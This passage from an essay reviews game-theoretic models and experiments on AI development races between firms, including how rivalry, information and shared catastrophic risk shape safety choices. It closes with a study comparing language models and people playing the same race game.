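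Madsen's finding is the hardest to explain as a saving of effort, because being careful takes no more thought when profits are 1 per cent below target than when they are 30 per cent below. An economist might answer that managers earn a bonus for reaching the target, so they gain most from cutting corners when it is just within reach. That could well be right, and the managers would then be acting rationally. But the company would be paying them to take risks that it might never have chosen.

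## The view that competition decides

Competition might leave a developer no better option than to cut safety, even if its estimates were accurate, its departments agreed and it sincerely cared about the public. If it slowed down, it would lose much of its chance of winning the market and still face the danger, because its rivals would keep building. This argument depends on a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that harms every competitor, whoever causes it.

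Leaders of AI companies describe their position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but called an enforceable agreement to slow down "very hard". Such remarks are convenient for people who would rather not slow down, so the view needs an argument that doesn't rely on their sincerity.

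### A small model of a race

This model is invented for illustration and is simpler than the published ones. Each of *n* firms chooses a speed *x* between 0 and 1, and going faster means testing less and skipping safeguards. A firm's chance of winning a prize *V* equals its share of the total speed. The chance of disaster is *h* times the average speed. If there is a disaster, every firm loses *D* and the winner doesn't collect the prize.

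If the speeds add up to *S*, a firm with speed *xᵢ* expects

*(xᵢ/S)(1 − hS/n)V − (hS/n)D*.

A little more speed improves the firm's odds of winning but adds to the danger. The two effects balance where

*(S − xᵢ)V/S² = h(V + D)/n*.

If every firm chooses the same speed, *S* equals *nx* and the condition becomes

*x = (n − 1)/[nh(1 + D/V)]*,

with a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no firm gains by changing its speed alone. The table uses *h* = 0.5 and *D* = *V*.

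| Firms | Speed | Chance of disaster | Each firm expects | A firm that quits alone expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.13*V* | −0.13*V* |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% | −0.11*V* | −0.22*V* |
| 5 | 0.80 | 40% | −0.28*V* | −0.32*V* |

Each of the five firms would be better off if none of them had started. But no firm quits, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face a 32 per cent chance of disaster from the other four, assuming they don't react. If they do react, they speed up to about 0.94, and the firm that quit expects to lose about 0.38*V*.

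An agreement to limit speed would help all five firms. If they all kept to a speed of 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 5 per cent and each firm would expect to gain 0.14*V*. But a firm that secretly went at full speed while the others kept to the agreement would expect 0.47*V*, so the agreement needs some way to detect cheating.

Firms in this model can also care about strangers, by counting some of the strangers' losses in *D*. If all five put *D* at nine times the prize, they slow from 0.8 to 0.16 and the chance of disaster falls from 40 to 8 per cent. This concern doesn't end the race, though, because each firm still expects to lose more by quitting (0.58*V*) than by staying in (0.54*V*).

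Better safety technology does not lower the equilibrium chance of disaster until firms reach full speed. That chance is *hx*, and below full speed firms raise *x* enough to cancel out any cut in *h*. If researchers cut *h* from 0.5 to 0.4, the five firms would speed up from 0.8 to 1 and the chance of disaster would stay at 40 per cent. Further cuts would lower the risk, because the firms could not go any faster.

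### Close races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c*, chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and gets a score of *c − s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at *1 − e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, explains that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

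Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is *Δ* above the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s − Δ*. Winning that way would be worth about *s − Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth *(1 − e)s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ/e*, so the leader can choose that level, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

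With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead gives a 40 per cent chance. If the two teams are level, each keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the other until none is left. A developer with a long lead can be careful without falling behind, an argument Redwood Research also makes in its essay on safety budgets.

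In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful team that loses does nothing to lower the risk. This assumption suits a danger that arises only when someone completes a very powerful system, but it suits accidents during development less well, since any competitor can have one.

### The number of developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

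They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the small model described earlier, that size is between two and three firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from a theory of when to invest under uncertainty. It calls the conditions in which firms invest at an expected loss the "suicide region".

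These results are easy to overinterpret, because a firm that expects a loss from the race may still be choosing correctly for itself. Each of the five firms in the table loses less by racing than by quitting, but they have no way to stop together.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Firms in such models go too fast both because they want to win and because they ignore the danger they create for others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each contributes.

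Gan's model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for research that makes its models more capable. Slower research gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn makes every later model less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of every lab.

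The model asks how large a cut in hazard a lab would want in return for one more month of delay. (When risks are small, cutting the hazard by 1 per cent takes about one percentage point off the chance of catastrophe.) With *N* labs and a monthly discount rate *r*, the answer is

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. Three labs acting together would accept a month's delay for a cut of 0.25 per cent, which is the discount rate. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that it adds, which raises the figure to 0.75 per cent. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5, so a racing lab refuses any delay that cuts the hazard by less than about 8.3 per cent.

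In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the research share that was best for the labs jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. If there were no contest but the labs still ignored the hazard they created for one another, the chance would be 12 per cent. Removing the contest therefore closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

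That figure depends heavily on the order of the steps. If labs first count all the hazard they add but still compete for the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 per cent, so ignoring the harm to others explains more of the gap than the prize does.

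Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses *κ* so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The numbers are therefore not estimates of how real labs behave. They show how strong the prize would have to be for well-informed labs to race that fast. Labs that underestimated the danger would need much less incentive. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, the contest would have to supply only about 1 per cent a month, instead of 7.5, to explain the same research share.

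The conclusion that racing is reckless also depends on whether researchers use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. If they learned nothing, neither the racing labs nor labs following the common rule would slow down in Gan's scenario, because a slower pace would only add months spent with dangerous systems.

### When fear is enough

A shared hazard can also restrain firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, imagine two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while both stay within the level safety research has reached. If either goes beyond it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

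Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the risk is the same however far beyond the safe level they go. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety research raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent a year, so if both race, each gains a net 10 per cent a year.

With these invented numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's result gives two thresholds for the risk, 10 and 20 per cent a year. Below 10 per cent, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because both do better by racing. Above 20 per cent, racing is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between the two thresholds, either outcome can last. Both firms prefer the safe pace, but they may still race if each expects the other to.

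Self-interest prevents a race only when the danger is large compared with the profits. A risk of 9 per cent a year would make disaster more likely than not within eight years, which the public would be unlikely to accept. The firms accept it because they count only their own lost profits. A somewhat greater danger could leave everyone safer by giving the firms enough reason to slow down.

### Whether more resources make AI safer

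A richer developer can pay for more safety work, but it can also build a more dangerous system. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) works out which effect is larger when firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety.

In this model, a firm's performance is *p = BXₚ^β*, where *Xₚ* is the computing power it uses for performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are *s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ)*, where *Xₛ* is the computing power it uses for safety. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a firm multiplies both amounts of computing power by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c^(α − θβ)*.

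If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a firm has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, doubling all its computing power lowers that chance to about 68 per cent when *θ* is 2, because the gain in performance adds more risk than the gain in safety removes. When *θ* is 0.5, doubling raises the chance to about 78 per cent. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for computing power makes identical competitors safer only if *θ* is greater than *α/β*.

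Making computing cheaper for one firm can have the opposite effect to making it cheaper for all. When safety gets harder as performance rises, a small discount for one firm may make the race closer or more intense, and so more dangerous. A very large discount leaves its rivals practically unable to compete, so the favoured firm can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety, bringing the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. A long lead has the same benefit in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Such an advantage also leaves one company in control of a very powerful technology, a danger that neither model includes.

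In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical market size. This turning point depends on how crowded the market is, whereas Jensen and colleagues' depends on the technology. Anyone who claims that cheaper chips make AI safer, or less safe, therefore needs evidence about both the market and the technology. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with computing power in the same regular way as performance, but they acknowledge that far less research supports this.

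The models also differ on the effect of progress in safety research. In the small model, firms respond to a modest improvement by speeding up enough to cancel all of its safety benefit. In Gan's scenario, they cancel only part of it. If each month of safety research there produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old speed, but only to 66 per cent once the labs sped up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with safety research can then develop faster and have less to gain from racing. The results differ because this model has a safe speed for firms to follow, while in the other two every speed carries some risk.

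### Whether it helps to see rivals' progress

Armstrong and colleagues concluded, surprisingly, that a race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Teams that know they are nearly level realize that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to cut safety to the minimum.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a nearly opposite conclusion in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. The danger comes from development, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning from the technology they have. A firm gains from continuing as long as its profits would grow faster than the hazard rate.

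If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where further progress is no longer worth the risk even to a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm can stop there without fear because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

Competition can still push that limit a long way out. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, profits grow at a rate of *β + γ/2* when the firms are level, where *γ* measures how strongly the market rewards the firm that is ahead. The hazard rate starts at *λ₀* and grows at rate *κ* (a different quantity from Gan's), so the limit is

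*(1/κ) log[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]*.

With *β* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.4 and *λ₀* = 0.2, firms that split the market evenly regardless of who leads stop after about 1.0 units of time, by which point the chance of disaster is 22 per cent. If *γ* is 1, firms can continue for about 3.5 units, by which point the chance is 78 per cent. So perfect information ends the race, but possibly too late to reduce the risk much.

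The race may never end if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind while it waits for its rival to notice, and the danger continues. If the wait is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, although the firms could also stop in finite time if they expected each other to. If firms notice quickly, the race ends soon after the limit in every equilibrium, provided that competition stays costly and the hazard doesn't grow without bound.

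Better information can keep firms racing when they don't trust one another. *Racing to Ruin* gives an example in which each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If the time unit is read as a year, the firms may stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the sooner that proof arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting. If the news takes less than about seven months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon.

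So little trust is enough in this example because the risk is extreme, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster from a year of racing. But anyone designing an inspection system faces the problem it describes. If every company makes the cooperative-sounding promise to stop as soon as others have verifiably stopped, none will stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* examines a different kind of secrecy, in which developers have more capable models inside the company than they sell to the public. A firm can therefore cheat on a safe pace for some time before its rival finds out, and the longer this lag, the larger the lead it can build. If the lag is too long, the firms can't sustain a safe pace unless the risk is high enough to restrain each of them anyway. An evaluator who works inside each company and reports on its unreleased models would shorten the lag.

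*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds more mixed effects. In its model, verification slows development but makes the final stage, when one firm may break away, less stable. The models differ mainly in what firms learn and whether they can still respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is ahead but choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has kept to a safe course and can respond. In practice, publishing benchmark scores does more to show who is ahead, while letting inspectors check whether a training run has stopped does more to show whether a developer has kept to a safe course.

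Gan goes further and asks what would happen if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race for the prize, and each lab's research would add to a hazard that it shared with the others. Labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. *Racing to the Precipice* finds danger when competitors are level, but this is consistent with Gan's result because its teams could still pull ahead by cutting safety. Gan's result depends on complete and immediate publication, whereas real labs publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

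### When one firm's restraint slows the others

When Anthropic argued for dropping its pledge to pause, it assumed that less careful developers would carry on. In the small model, how the other developers respond depends on how many there are. If one of two firms halves its speed from 0.5 to 0.25, the other slows a little, to about 0.46, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 to about 18 per cent. If one of five halves its speed from 0.8 to 0.4, the other four speed up to about 0.87, and the chance of disaster falls only from 40 to about 39 per cent.

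A firm that is faster than its only rival is already likely to win, so it gains little from more speed. When there are four rivals, none of the remaining firms has a comfortable lead, and each can win a larger share of the prize with the same extra effort than it could against one.

Gan similarly finds that when one of *N* labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than *N(N − 2)* times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, any prize meets this condition. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that value, and with five, more than fifteen times.

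A large cut by one lab can change its rivals' behaviour even when a small one doesn't. In Gan's scenario with three labs, the prize is exactly at the boundary, so rivals don't react if one lab slows down slightly. If that lab practically stops capability research, however, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction of 18 percentage points is only 27 per cent of the reduction the same cut would achieve if it bound every lab, but it is still useful.

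A conditional commitment may work better than an unconditional one. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can sustain a safe pace if each promises to keep to it as long as the other does, and to race otherwise. The threat is credible when the risk is moderate, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows temporarily against a rival that always races has an expected payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing is a mistake there because it only lets the rival catch up. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to a permanently safe pace.

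### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

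Gan concludes that the audits will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. They might lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, all that would remain. If they did the same safety work under a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

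The first conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord. The model has no auditor to find faults and no board to hold back a release, and Gan says the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works. OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays, according to its chair, so a committee may slow a company even if no written rule limits its speed. Gan's argument is more persuasive about what happens after such a delay. The company will want to make up the lost time, and its competitors have no duty to wait.

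### Do customers punish unsafe products?

An obvious objection to all these models is that customers avoid unsafe products. In Tsoy's model of the chatbot market, a provider can often charge more for a safer chatbot. If safety helps a developer win, competition should produce more of it.

Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or even negative *θ*. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. If making a car better also makes it safer, developers face little or no trade-off and can compete closely without giving up much safety.

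The small model can also include customers who care less about which firm is fastest. Suppose a firm needs four times the speed, instead of twice, to double its odds against a rival. Five firms then choose a speed of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 40 to 25 per cent, the same as with two firms in the original race. The labs in Gan's model respond even more strongly. If a head start is half as decisive, they cut capability research from 50 to 8 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

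The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that being first is worth as much as the race models assume. Many businesses can switch to a better AI model a few months later, so a developer that sells to them may lose little by releasing second. Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of what the labs try to maximise, so it omits one ordinary reason to spend less on research.

But customers, like the bank described earlier, reward safety only where they would notice its absence, and after a global disaster they would be unable to change supplier. Competition for customers can then make things worse by drawing safety staff towards the faults customers complain about.

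### How much choice competition leaves

These models support the claim that rivals can make a careful developer take risks it would otherwise refuse. They give less support to the stronger claim that developers' own estimates of risk hardly matter. In the small model with five firms, doubling *h* from 0.5 to 1 halves the firms' speed, so the firms respond strongly to the danger even while racing.

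Firms fail to respond to greater risk only when they are all already at full speed. If *h* is 0.2, the five firms would like to go faster than the maximum, and they would still choose the maximum if *h* rose to 0.3, even though the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 30 per cent. In Gan's model, labs reach such a ceiling when there are four or more of them. Evidence that developers slow down when an AI model looks more dangerous would therefore be consistent with the race models, but it would show that those developers still had some choice.

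Developers that don't slow down may be at the ceiling, or they may have misjudged the risk, which all these models assume firms know. The models also allow leaders' beliefs about one another to affect the outcome. Where either racing or a safe pace can last, two industries with the same technology, profits and number of firms could differ, with one racing and the other keeping a safe pace, because their leaders expected different things of their rivals.

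## Do people in a race respond to risk or to rivals?

The race models assume that firms do not underestimate the danger of their race. Firms that do underestimate it make disaster much more likely. In the two-firm version of the small model above, each firm chose a speed of 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 25 per cent. If both firms believe that the hazard is half its true size, they double their speed to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent. Both think the risk is still 25 per cent and expect to gain 0.13*V* each, but on average each loses 0.25*V*.

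Suppose only one firm makes the mistake, and each adjusts to the other's speed. The mistaken firm speeds up to about 0.89, its rival slows to about 0.44, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. The mistaken firm's average gain falls only from 0.13*V* to 0.11*V*, because it is now twice as likely as its rival to win. The firm that judged the risk correctly goes from gaining 0.13*V* to losing 0.11*V*. Firms won't learn to estimate risk better from a race like this, because most of the loss falls on the firm that didn't make the error.

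### The most optimistic party moves first

Differing estimates can cause harm even when nobody is competing for a prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several parties who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a step that affects them all, and each takes it if its own estimate of the step's value is positive. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* parties goes ahead is

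*1 − (1 − p)^N*.

If the harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates (one standard deviation), a single party mistakes it for a benefit about 16 per cent of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, as in the winner's curse that Trout discusses.

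Publishing a model's weights is a good example of the unilateralist's curse. If five developers have similar models and four of them decide that publication would do more harm than good, the fifth can still publish, and nobody can take the weights back. The curse describes an ordinary race less well, because the second and third developers to go ahead add more danger. It can also undermine restraint, because if a pause works only when all five developers join, the one that sees the least value in pausing can end it.

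A party that understood its position would be more cautious, because its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that would probably mean the others saw something bad. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two parties should each act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four parties only if it exceeds 1 standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people discussing the curse informally often forget this and treat it as a problem for all well-meaning parties when, strictly speaking, it applies only to naive ones.

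The essay considers 15 parties who each judge a step correctly 75 per cent of the time, when the step is as likely to be good as bad. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful step goes ahead 99 per cent of the time. Parties that allow for the curse act on a favourable judgement only about 15 per cent of the time. This cuts that figure to 43 per cent, but they also miss 18 per cent of good steps. Letting one of the 15 decide for all would work slightly better, with an error rate of 25 per cent. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

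So even very rational parties benefit a lot from deciding together. Boundedly rational parties need to decide together even more, because to correct their decisions individually, they would have to know how many others could act and how reliable everyone's estimates are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this. The essay is more hopeful, citing research that found that firms bid very rationally in federal auctions. But firms that bid often can learn from their mistakes, which AI developers can't safely do when the mistakes are catastrophes.

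*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the name for a different mistake. Suppose a firm thinks its own system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. The firm then believes that finishing first would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and the worse the disaster, the more that cut is worth. So the firms that fear disaster most have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. If two firms each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

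### A race between strangers

Testing whether people in a race respond to risk or to rivals requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other constant. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) varied the risk. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technological race.

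In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each time. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

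At the end of the race, a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback. Both players could see their current risk, position and past choices on the screen.

These are the average earnings, in units, of players who never change their choice.

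| Player and rival | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a 10 per cent cap, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, a player who must choose one action for the whole race does best by matching the rival, although at 90 per cent matching an Unsafe rival gains almost nothing. Players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent cap, this carries a risk of only 10 per cent and earns about 99 units on average. Players therefore had good financial reasons to watch their rivals, and those who copied a rival's Unsafe choice may still have been thinking about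 risk.

### What the players did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, both of which failed. They expected people to play Safe more often with a 90 per cent cap than with a 60 per cent one. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time with the 60 per cent cap and 56.4 per cent with the 90 per cent cap. A rough calculation from the size and spread of the two groups suggests that raising the cap is unlikely to have reduced Unsafe choices by more than about seven percentage points. A winner who played Unsafe as often as the average participant would have had a 33 per cent chance of losing everything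 with the 60 per cent cap and a 51 per cent chance with the 90 per cent cap.

The 10 per cent cap was added after the first results came in. Participants with this cap chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that people respond somewhat to a very large change in risk. But this group played months later and was 69 per cent South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with the 60 per cent cap. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambles, neither of the higher caps makes a significant difference.

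After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In their fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by *e^0.607*, or about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time. These figures apply to a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was in an average position.

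This analysis is exploratory because the researchers chose it after seeing the data. Anyone who tests 20 unrelated patterns in pure noise has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one with a *p*-value below 0.05. The result for the rival's choice is unlikely to be luck alone, but the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value alone would indicate. The researchers had planned to use a type of regression that lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that type of regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), and the odds rise by a third instead of four-fifths.

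The planned regression may understate the effect, because two players who provoke each other throughout a race will raise their pair's general level of Unsafe play. The other regression may overstate it. A rival's Unsafe choice in round six may be a reaction to the player's own Unsafe choices in rounds four and five, and a player who likes Unsafe would then seem to be responding to the rival. This is why Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as cause and effect. An experiment with a computerised rival that played Unsafe at random would show how large the effect is.

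The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker, although the paper's title puts it first. In the fullest regression, each step of lead multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048), but the *p*-value rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. The estimate also applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a slightly positive effect of being ahead. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no clear sign that players who are behind take more risks.

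The experiment provides good evidence that raising an already high risk has little effect on how people play, moderate evidence that they respond to a rival's last move, and only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. These factors leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Because everyone had a rival, the experiment can't show how people would have played without one.

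### How unsafe strategies spread

The theory behind the experiment comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Its model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of others who earn more instead of working out the best move themselves. Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some start Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

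Suppose that the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, that Unsafe players move *s* times as fast, and that they lose everything with probability *r*. If everyone plays Unsafe, they collect prizes *s* times as often but keep them only with probability *1 − r*. They would therefore do better if everyone played Safe whenever

*r > 1 − 1/s*.

Whether Safe play spreads is another matter. A Safe player gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, and gets there faster. If players meet both kinds equally often, Safe earns more only when *1/2 > (3/2)s(1 − r)*, or

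*r > 1 − 1/(3s)*.

With the experiment's speed advantage of 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them is a dilemma, in which everyone would be better off Safe but Unsafe takes over. The experiment's three caps fall on different sides of these limits. Taken at face value, the theory predicts Unsafe play at 10 and 60 per cent and Safe play at 90, so the change that made no difference to real people is the one that should have mattered most. (The match is only approximate, because the experiment's prize was less dominant and only winners could suffer a setback.)

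Fernández Domingos and Han then revised the model. Many participants had opened with Unsafe and afterwards reacted to their rivals, so a fourth strategy starts Unsafe and then copies the rival. The new model also has to say how closely players follow the money. A player who earns *f_B* copies another who earns *f_A* with probability

*1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))*,

where *β* is the strength of selection. When *β* is zero, copying is a coin toss. With *β* at 2, a player is practically certain to copy someone who earns 10 units more. Players also switch to a random strategy from time to time, at a mutation rate *μ*.

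With strong selection, the most common strategy is always playing Unsafe under the 10 per cent cap, opening Unsafe and then copying under the 60 per cent cap, and opening Safe and then copying under the 90 per cent cap. Unsafe play falls from about 98 per cent under the 60 per cent cap to 2 per cent under the 90 per cent cap, which is very different from what people did. Fernández Domingos and Han get their best fit with *μ* at 0.05 and *β* at only 0.01. At that *β*, a player who sees someone earning 10 units more copies them 52.5 per cent of the time.

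The fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. If players chose among the four strategies at random, they would play Unsafe exactly half the time whatever the cap, because every strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. A model with very weak selection therefore predicts a rate near half, and the payoffs need to raise it only slightly to match the observed 56 to 64 per cent. The model is a reasonable account of how copying could sustain unsafe play, but Fernández Domingos and Han added the fourth strategy after seeing how people played, so the same data can't also confirm it.

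Who competes with whom may matter too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the earlier race on networks in which a few players have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe play was much less common than in a population where anyone could meet anyone. Giving every player the same small number of rivals made almost no difference. The leading AI companies mostly compete directly with all the others, so they look more like the cases without that reduction in unsafe play.

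### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compared language models with the human participants in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the rates for seven models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent.

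Some models responded to the cap far more than people did.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 went further, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. The AI models also differed in how they responded to rivals. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for nearly half of the predictive weight for people and a similar share for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano.

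Individual people varied much more than copies of the same model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, people appeared in all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play was within two points of the human average, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. A model can therefore match the average human rate for quite different reasons.

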